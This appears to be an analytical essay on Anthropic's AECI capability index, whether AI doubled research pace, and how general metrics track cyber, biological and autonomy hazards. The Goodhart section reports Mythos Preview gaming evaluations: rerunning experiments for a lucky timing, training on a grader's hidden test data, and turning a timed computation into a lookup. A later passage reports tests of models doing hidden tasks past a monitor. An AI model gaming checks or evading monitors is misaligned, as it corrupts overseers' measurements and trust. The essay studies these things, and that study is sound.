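Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Since April 2026, Anthropic has measured that pace partly by the slope of its composite index, the AECI. The first result, for Claude Mythos Preview, was a slope between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

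### Fitting two lines

A steady slope would let Anthropic rule out an acceleration caused by AI. But Anthropic doesn't treat a steeper slope as proof of one, because more staff, better tools or more computing power could also make the slope steeper. A steeper slope therefore leads only to an investigation and doesn't trigger safeguards by itself.

To calculate the slope, Anthropic takes each model's highest score across its reasoning settings and plots it against the date. It leaves out any model that didn't advance the company's frontier. It then picks one of the remaining models as the breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview it did this three times, with each of the three previous frontier models as the breakpoint. These were the lowest and highest results, in index points a year:

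| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anthropic did not say which breakpoint was correct. The ratios range from just under 2 to far above it.

Anthropic ran two checks. It recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and it refitted the whole index at each past release date using only the data available at the time. The second check matters because a new model has few benchmarks at its own level, so every new model might appear to break the trend at release and then return to it as harder tests arrive. If that had happened with earlier models, the Mythos Preview result would be weak evidence of acceleration.

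Anthropic gave no figures from either check. It wrote that the first check was meant to confirm the "relative stability" of the ratio, but it concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Outsiders therefore don't know how small the ratio became in the least favourable version.

### How one jump changes the ratio

A steeper fitted line doesn't have to mean faster continuing progress. Suppose an index always rises at the same pace, except that one new model scores several points above the line. If the breakpoint model was on the old line, joining it to the new model gives a slope ratio of:

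ratio = 1 + J / (g × t)

J is the height of the jump in points, g is the normal yearly rise, and t is the time in years between the two models.

Anthropic supplied values for J and g in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after the Mythos Preview card. A line through eight frontier models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that pace, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. A single jump of that size produces these ratios:

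| Time from breakpoint to new model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 a little over four months before, so the formula gives ratios of about 3.6 and 2.2. Anthropic's fits gave 4.28 and 1.86, again with a higher ratio for the more recent model. In this example, any breakpoint within five months of the new model would show a doubling even though the normal pace never changed.

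Release dates matter for the same reason. If Anthropic had announced an identical Mythos Preview two months later, the ratio from the Opus 4.6 breakpoint would have been about 1.8 instead of 3.6. The timing of a release could therefore have moved the result across the threshold.

Errors in a single score also have a large effect on the ratio. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Because the later segment has only two models, varying the score across that interval moves the ratio from 3.6 to between 2.4 and 5.3. The earlier slope is also uncertain. Dividing the later slope of 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 raises the lowest ratio from 1.86 to 2.1. This comparison is rough because the slopes come from different fits, but it suggests that a small change in the earlier slope can move the ratio from just under 2 to just over 2.

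### Outside readings of the jump

Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the jump to Mythos models being larger than Opus models. His evidence is that Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old trend line. Anthropic put it about one point above, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error. Ryan Greenblatt has similarly speculated that Anthropic scaled up or improved pretraining. Under either explanation, the gain would happen once, and later models would improve at the old pace from a higher starting point.

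Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so it could have helped with Opus 4.7 for at most about seven weeks.

Other outsiders asked whether the jump was as large as it looked, since most of Anthropic's benchmarks are private. Ramez Naam used an AI model to convert the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive gain. However, his converted score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one, so the conversion probably contains errors. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The jump is therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact of Anthropic's own tests, though a large gain in one field is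 only weak evidence about the slope of a general index.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up and argued that AI had not doubled it. It gave what it called four independent reasons.

Anthropic first examined where the gains came from by interviewing the people behind the advances it could identify. It reported that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because the company considers the details too sensitive to publish, although it told external reviewers more. The interviews are also incomplete evidence, because researchers know who had an idea but may not know how much longer the experiments would have taken without AI-written code. In the last quarter of 2025, when some of this work was presumably under way, Anthropic's staff were already merging 2.5 times as much code per person as before.

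The best outside support for Anthropic's account comes from METR, which later examined the company's internal evidence and partly agreed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic also argued that Mythos Preview can't have caused the rise that ended with its own score, because any AI help in building it came from earlier models. Anyone can check this argument, and it is correct about the timing. But it doesn't show that the pace stayed below the threshold. If earlier models had doubled the pace of research, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold before Mythos Preview existed. The argument is more useful as a reason to look next at the models that Mythos Preview helped to build.

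The third reason was that a fourfold gain in staff output doesn't make progress four times as fast. Outsiders can check this reasoning but not Anthropic's conversion from staff output to progress, which relies on an unpublished estimate. Greenblatt estimated that this gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is below the threshold but close to it.

Anthropic described several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic did not publish a list of these claims, so outsiders cannot judge how overstated they were. It also acknowledged that it followed up only positive claims and would have missed any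 contribution that staff had underrated.

These cases suggest that Mythos Preview was not yet an independent researcher. They are less informative about how much it could speed up research, because a model that reliably carries out other people's ideas could still speed it up a great deal. The cases also date from after Mythos Preview was built, so they can't explain why the slope had already risen.

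The four reasons are less independent than Anthropic suggests, because three of them depend heavily on what its staff reported. Together they make a doubling caused by AI seem unlikely in April 2026, mainly because of the interviews. But the index was meant to rule out acceleration and had failed to do so, so the decision rested on evidence that the public could not see.

### The models that followed

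Scores from later models were a better test of whether Mythos Preview had started a lasting acceleration. If it had, the new scores should move further and further above the old trend line. If it was a one-time jump, they should rise at the old pace along a higher line.

The next table lists Anthropic's published scores. Anthropic refits the index for each report, so some models have two scores. The last column converts the width of the first interval into months of progress at 13.6 points a year.

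| Model | Released in 2026 | First exact score (95% interval) | September refit | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | Not given | 5.9 months |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) | 7.1 months |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) | 8.2 months |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) | Same | 9.5 months |

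Mythos 5 came nine weeks after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, almost exactly the gain expected at the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upward and then continued at its old pace. METR tested a snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found a "roughly on-trend" advance, though it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and relied partly on information from Anthropic.

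This result was weaker evidence than it looked. At twice the old pace, Mythos 5 would have gained 4.7 points instead of 2.4, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in its score.

Opus 5 complicated the explanation based on size. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had stayed on the earlier trend line, but Opus 5 scored above it by about as much as the Mythos models had. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on outputs from a Mythos model, or the research behind Mythos Preview may also work in smaller models. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". It added that staff had adopted Opus 5 more slowly than it would expect after a large practical gain in research ability.

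Anthropic's handling of Opus 5 also showed that the method leaves room for discretion over which models count. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had measured, but the company treated it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope calculation, reasoning that its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. That rule would be reasonable if applied consistently, but Anthropic had counted Mythos 5 as a frontier model even though its interval overlapped heavily with that of Mythos Preview. By September, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier.

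Anthropic was more definite with Mythos 5.1, describing the Mythos Preview jump as a "one-time event" that had raised the trend line without making it steeper. The gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in the June fit and the gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in the September fit total 4.9 points in 147 days. This is about 12 points a year, slightly below the old pace. Double the old pace would have produced 10.9 points over the same period.

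The scores clearly favour a one-time jump, but they don't quite exclude a doubling. If the errors in the Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 scores are independent, the 95% margin on the gain is about 6.3 points, and the true gain could be as high as 11.2. The real margin could be smaller, because an unrepresentative set of benchmarks would affect both models similarly. It could also be larger, because Anthropic's method of resampling benchmarks probably makes its intervals too narrow.

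More testing has not solved the problem so far. Between June and September, the number of benchmarks behind the Mythos 5 score rose from 67 to 97, but its interval widened from 8.1 to 9.2 points. Many of the added benchmarks were presumably too easy to provide much information about the model. The score fell by 1.8 points in the refit, a drop equal to about seven weeks of progress at the old pace.

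Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 later in September. It judged the model's AI-research ability to be at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1 and again saw no sustained doubling caused by AI.

### METR's estimate from inside the company

In November, METR published a less reassuring analysis of the same index. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducting about fifteen interviews and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

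The one-time jump explains part of this difference, because METR's later period includes Mythos Preview. A five-month jump would turn a year of ordinary progress into 17 months' worth, a ratio of 1.4, while METR's estimate implies nearly 23 months' worth. On these figures, the jump accounts for about half of the acceleration.

METR's larger estimate could also reflect models missing from the table. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but had restricted access to the models themselves. Anthropic has trained models that it doesn't plan to release, including one it calls Model 2. A slope based only on released models could miss an acceleration already under way inside the company.

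But METR's result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the ratio may have fallen because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic would be a measurement error.

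METR and Anthropic disagree more about the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9 in METR's ratio, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. That is below the "AI-attributable 2×" that Anthropic looks for in its system cards. The threshold in the policy itself is less strict, requiring a doubling of the overall pace with AI as a plausible and substantial cause. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is very close to that doubling.

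Anthropic's private estimate was also close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August risk report, which put AI's speedup of research at less than a factor of two, with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

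METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR is right to separate these judgements, because models can cross an early-warning threshold while the present danger is small. Reporting a plausible crossing would have warned outsiders when the warning was most useful.

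The public still can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all the evidence might therefore not produce agreement, but it would let other researchers try different breakpoints and model lists.

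Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's assessment, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It again decided that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold. METR had thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but it wrote this in September, before completing its larger study. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision. He thinks the company's threshold judgements usually turn out well but ultimately depend on "vibes".

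### What so few models can show

When Mythos Preview appeared, the earlier line was based on eight models and the later one on as few as two. That was enough data to show that the newest model was unusual, but not whether the pace had changed.

A doubled pace becomes easier to detect over time, because the gap between it and the old pace grows by 13.6 points a year. With errors as large as those for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would need about eight months of scores for an 80% chance of telling the two paces apart. If the pace had doubled, the company would by then have made 16 months of progress at the old pace. Including the models in between would shorten the wait somewhat, but only if their errors were not all in the same direction.

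Anthropic could make the test more useful by setting its rules in advance. It could name the breakpoint before it scores the next model, include internal models from the date staff first use them, and state how large a gain a model needs to count as part of the frontier. It should also decide how many one-time jumps amount to an acceleration. A jump of 5.8 points every six months would raise the average pace from 13.6 to 25.2 points a year, a ratio of 1.85, even if each jump had its own explanation.

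## How closely general metrics track biological, cyber and autonomy hazards

Anthropic uses its index, the AECI, to apply a threshold for whether AI progress is speeding up, which is close to what the index measures. A developer that used a general measure to trigger safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks would also have to assume that dangerous skills rise along with general ability. Benchmark data support this assumption fairly well across models released years apart, but much less well among the few models at the frontier.

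### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten standard benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark correlated above 0.76 with that factor. A correlation of 0.76 leaves 42% of the variation in a benchmark's scores unexplained (1 − 0.76²), so even in this data a particular skill could differ quite a lot from general ability.

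*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure, 79.4%, for a snapshot of frontier models. The figure is much lower in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the main component captures only about half of the variation in the data behind Epoch AI's public index.

These percentages are not directly comparable. The last two come from principal component analysis, which has no separate term for errors specific to one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the method's capability estimates therefore absorb some of that error, while a factor model can separate it from capability. The percentages also depend on which benchmarks are included. Adding three more coding tests to a set that is already mostly coding would raise the main factor's share even if the models stayed the same.

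Correlations between pairs of benchmarks are easier to interpret. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference suggests that a general index provides useful information even about skills it doesn't test.

Older evidence suggests that the pattern extends to dangerous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared a general capabilities score with benchmarks that supposedly measured safety, and found that about half of these benchmarks closely tracked general capability or training compute. Its measure of weaponization risk had a significant negative correlation with capability. Higher scores on this measure indicate a safer model, so the more capable models of the time also tended to contain more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

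### Why a strong correlation can fail at the frontier

Epoch AI warns that comparing models from a wide range of dates makes correlations look stronger, because models separated by years differ on almost any task. In its example, METR's task horizons and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath correlate strongly over the long run, but current models rank differently on them. A developer deciding on safeguards for a new model cares about the differences among current models.

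A simple calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the level of a hazard equals a model's index score plus an error, which is positive for models that are unusually good at the dangerous skill. If index scores have a standard deviation of s, and their correlation with the hazard is r, the standard deviation of the error is:

error = s × √(1/r² − 1)

On an index that rises 15 points a year, the scores of models released evenly over 28 months have a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with about 2 for models released within five and a half months of each other. The next table shows the correlation that remains among the recent models when the error is calculated from the long period.

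| Correlation over 28 months | Typical error in index points | Equivalent progress | Correlation among recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.3 | 2.6 months | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 4.8 | 3.9 months | 0.38 |
| 0.73 | 9.4 | 7.5 months | 0.21 |

With a long-run correlation of 0.9, the index explains 81% of the variation in the hazard across all models, but only about 15% among recent ones. One model in 40 would be more than seven and a half months ahead of the hazard level its index score predicts.

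The errors in the last two rows are close to the 5 and 10 points of uncertainty in the earlier example of where to set a trigger. In that example, the larger uncertainty meant that the developer had to act about six months sooner. So even with a correlation of 0.73, a developer that relied on the index alone would have to act months earlier to allow for the error.

### Task horizons in cybersecurity

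The best evidence on how fast a specific hazard grows comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures task horizons on security problems such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Applying the same 80% standard to METR's software results, AISI found a doubling time of 4.2 months. At these rates, the cyber horizon would grow 5.9-fold in a year and the software horizon 7.2-fold. That difference is fairly small given the uncertainty in both estimates.

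The general measure would have forecast growth in cyber skills better than AISI's first cyber estimate. Before its January revision, METR put the doubling time for software tasks at 165 days, or 5.4 months. A planner who assumed that cyber skills would follow software skills would have expected 4.7-fold growth in a year, while one using AISI's November figure would have expected 2.8-fold growth. This is only one case, and the two organisations covered different periods. But cybersecurity tasks have a lot in common with other software tasks, and METR had more data.

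Neither trend predicted the next models' performance very well. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above AISI's 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI was also running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

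AISI could estimate a time horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate one. The limit makes models comparable, but the resulting estimate understates what a well-funded attacker could do. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, models had up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks they would have improved further with more.

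Those simulations also showed that a hazard can change quickly between releases. An early snapshot of Mythos Preview failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, but a later snapshot completed it in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Still, a developer that measured general capability only once, on an early snapshot, could have underestimated the finished model's cyber skills.

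### The exploit gap between Mythos and Opus models

Results on tests of particular cyber skills diverge much more than the horizons do. Anthropic gave its models crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits that would copy a secret file. The models worked on the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of Firefox's usual protections missing. Anthropic also ran CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a known software flaw from a description.

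| Model | AECI, June 2026 | CyberGym | Working Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 155 (estimated) | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 83.1% | 70.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 83.8% | 88.4% |

The estimate for Opus 4.8 assumes that the model was on Anthropic's old trend line, as the company's chart shows. On that assumption, Mythos 5 was about six points ahead of Opus 4.8, or five and a half months of ordinary progress. Mythos 5 led by less than six percentage points on CyberGym but produced ten times as many working exploits.

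Because of this difference, Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passes most blocked cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic was therefore willing to let the public use Opus 4.8 for work that it would not allow the stronger model to do.

Such a large gap could have two explanations. Exploit writing may depend on general capability but improve very steeply once models reach a certain level. On the logistic curve behind the index, the scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 imply that four more index points, or about three and a half months of progress, would raise a model's success rate on the Firefox test from 20% to 80%. Or exploit writing may be a partly separate skill that Anthropic's larger or differently trained models happen to have.

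Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, even though it scored slightly higher on the index in the September refit reported by Anthropic. This suggests that exploit-writing ability depends on more than general capability.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, September 2026 | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |
| Crashed open-source software | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
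| Hijacked open-source software (number of targets) | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| At least partial control of Firefox | 90.0% | 87.2% | At least 98.0% |
| Working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 52.4% | 98.0% |

This result favours the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The 95% interval on each index score is more than nine points wide, and on the steep curve, an error of about four points in the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 could explain their exploit scores. Under either explanation, a developer can't rely on the index to choose safeguards, because it either doesn't measure the hazard or is too imprecise to track a hazard that changes so much within a few points.

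The table also shows that Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at causing crashes and gaining partial control, but often failed to turn partial control into a working exploit. Opus 4.8 had the same weakness more severely in May. Two months later, Opus 5 could finish over half of its exploits. A direct test that gives credit for partial control can therefore provide some early warning that a general index doesn't.

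Overall, general measures rise along with cyber hazards but give little advance notice of them. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend when the company tested it, so a threshold set at a three-point gain would have triggered full cyber tests. But the index jumped with the same model that made working exploits common, and earlier scores would not have given the company time to prepare.

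### Virology questions and real expertise

In biology, scores on the standard knowledge test, the Virology Capabilities Test, are now too close together to distinguish the models well. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 all score between 0.55 and 0.59 on the current version, far above the human experts. Mythos 5 has the highest virology score of the three but the lowest score on the general capability index.

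Scores from slightly older models suggest the opposite. On the earlier version of the test, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored 0.57 and 0.56. If the three Opus models were at or near Anthropic's trend line, the correlation between virology and index scores across the five models is about 0.85. Among the three newer models it is slightly negative. Samples this small can't establish a correlation, and one can easily appear or disappear depending on which models the developer includes. In the older group, the correlation comes mostly from the gap between the Opus and Mythos models. Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on virology than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released six weeks earlier.

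Exercises with human experts are closer to the real danger, and their results track the index even less well. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher on the index than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5, but biologists saw very different changes.

They described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated. In one exercise, teams of one biologist and one specialist in using AI planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease experts. The teams wrote their plans in 16 hours, and graders thought the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Mythos 5.1 was not a comparable improvement. Biology experts who had used both rated it no better than Mythos 5, and sometimes worse. When Anthropic repeated the team exercise, the teams with subject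 experts did slightly better than those with general biologists.

The exercises involved only five or six teams each, and some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses may have been worse in the special version Anthropic tested. Still, equal gains on the index did not bring equal gains in biological risk in this case.

Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons rather than known ones. The company considers scarce expertise the main barrier to making new weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called that conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

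Automated tests did not settle whether Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold. In one test, a model has to predict how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function and then design better ones. Both models scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on the prediction task, but Anthropic could not make their designs in a laboratory to see whether they would work. Anthropic judged that the models were below the threshold because they rarely had original ideas, accepted a user's poor assumptions and failed to see how errors would build up over a long project. Mythos 5.1 also sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited, and only people who already know the subject are likely to catch such mistakes.

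These are mostly weaknesses in general judgement, so a different kind of general measure might track this hazard better than virology questions do. METR found a similar pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research. The model was very good at speeding up the training of a small language model, where every attempt gets a clear score, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. An index with many open-ended research and judgement tasks could rise before models can replace specialist biologists. Current indices contain few such tasks because they are hard to grade.

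A broader measure would also address Mowshowitz's worry about the threshold itself, which is that Anthropic now looks only at whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other routes to a new weapon. A model could make a team of ordinary biologists several times as productive without replacing any leading specialist. A measure of research productivity might detect that gain, which a test designed around specialist expertise could miss.

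A trigger based on general capability, if set now, would come too late for known weapons. Models outscored virologists on the standard test well before the latest releases, and a UK government summary of AISI's first trends report already described models helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. For new weapons, current indices largely fail to measure what experts consider the remaining obstacle.

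### Model 2 and the limits of an index for autonomy

Automated AI research should be the easiest hazard for a general index to track, because the same coding and reasoning skills raise both the index score and the risk. An unreleased Anthropic model suggests that even these two are only loosely correlated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a company statement describing Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that Anthropic trains without intending to release. Staff use it heavily for coding and other work.

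According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August risk report, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, about six weeks of progress at the old pace. But on CoBench, Anthropic's test of diagnosing real problems from its own research, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on CoBench, higher than Mythos 5, despite its lower index score.

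Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the wide range of skills a public model needs, so the index understates how useful it is inside the company. This is plausible, and it would be a serious weakness in an index trigger. A developer may have good commercial reasons to train a model mainly for its own research, and a general index would barely reflect that model's most important ability.

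The index is also a poor predictor of when a model might score 85% on CoBench, which is what Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score. The next calculation assumes that CoBench scores follow a logistic curve and that the index rises 13.6 points a year.

| Models used to estimate the trend | Index points needed to reach 85% | Time at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 3.6 | 3 months |
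| Mythos Preview and Model 2 | 14.3 | 13 months |

Reaching 85% would not prove that a model could replace researchers, since Anthropic treats the figure as a minimum. But a developer that needed six months to build safeguards would finish too late if the first estimate is right, and would have plenty of time if the second is. The disagreement may be partly due to CoBench. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1's tendency to run shorter investigations may explain why it scored below Opus 5.

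Differences in persistence seem to explain other surprising results too. In June, Anthropic reran its test of speeding up language-model training on identical hardware. Opus 4.7 achieved a 51-fold speed-up, but its successor, Opus 4.8, achieved only a 33-fold one. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, although its best attempts were nearly as good as Opus 4.7's. Persistence matters a great deal for autonomy, but a general index averages it with knowledge and reasoning, which changed in the opposite direction or hardly at all.

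A model might also act against its developer's wishes without anyone noticing. Anthropic tests whether its models can carry out hidden tasks while another model monitors them. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on two of these tests, despite its higher index score. After a further index gain of similar size, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, another of these tests, but did no better than Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena.

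A general index is a useful but imprecise leading indicator of automated research. It can show that models are approaching the level at which they might greatly speed up research, but it may miss a model built for that purpose. It provides very little information about whether a model can evade oversight.

### Removing dangerous material from training

In the cases so far, there is no clear sign that developers intended the differences between general and hazardous ability. A developer could also create such a difference deliberately, for example by removing cyberattack material from a model's training data. The filtered model might then be less dangerous than another model with the same general score, which would violate Prentice's criterion for surrogates.

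In cybersecurity, the difference would probably be modest. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary knowledge of how software works, and a developer can't remove that without making the model worse at programming. A model that becomes much better at programming will probably also become better at attacking software, even if its developer tries to prevent this. That is a reason to use general measures for cyber hazards, at least as a gate.

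Filtering training data might separate hazardous skills from general capability more effectively in biology, because a model can presumably learn to program and do mathematics without reading detailed virology. But if a developer publishes the weights of a filtered model, someone who has the removed material could try to restore the missing skills by training the model further. The modified copy might have almost the same general score as the original.

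The error from filtering is relatively safe because a trigger based on general capability would bring in safeguards somewhat earlier than necessary. Adding exploit-writing exercises or unpublished virology data to training would cause the opposite error. The model could become dangerous while its general score stayed below the trigger, and the index scores of models trained in the usual way would not reveal the danger.

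## How developers and models could distort the metrics

Any general measure can become less reliable once developers or models have a reason to change its value. This is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this original version and distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

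### Four ways a measure can fail

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height predicts skill imperfectly, so the tallest players will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. The same thing happens in AI measurement when someone reports the best of many noisy results. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Mythos Preview finished optimising some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in search of a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58.

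Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a measure pushes it outside the range where it tracked the goal. When a weak model gets better at programming, it solves more problems on a coding benchmark. Near the top of the scale, many unsolved problems may have faulty tests, and a higher score may mainly mean that the model has seen the answers.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal rise together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model, a program that learns to grade answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher grades. Choosing the answers with the highest grades then selects longer answers that are no better.

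Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a person or the model itself manipulates the measure. Mythos Preview did this when it trained its forecasting model on the grader's hidden test data.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from pursuing a score depends on how often the score is very wrong. A higher score usually remains a good sign if large errors are rare, but if they are common enough, pursuing the score can stop helping the real goal or even harm it. This is a reason to prefer scores with an upper limit. A percentage can't exceed 100, however a model cheats, but a speed-up has no limit. In the other new cheat that Anthropic found, Mythos Preview reduced a timed computation to looking up an answer, which could have produced an enormous speed-up if nobody had checked.

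### Training on the test

A company selling a product usually wants high scores. It can get them without improving the model if the test questions are in the training data, which researchers call contamination.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, shows how test material can end up in training data. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose code many developers use to train models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All three could recite parts of some problems or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. These results don't show that any developer cheated on purpose, since popular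 code is hard to keep out of training data.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required details missing from the problem description. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be unlikely to score above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026.

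The best score had been 74.9% six months earlier. If the benchmark had a slope of 0.1, as in the earlier example of an index, that six-point gain would correspond to 3.5 index points, or nearly three months of progress. If a trigger relied on this benchmark alone, no one could determine from it how much of the gain came from better programming.

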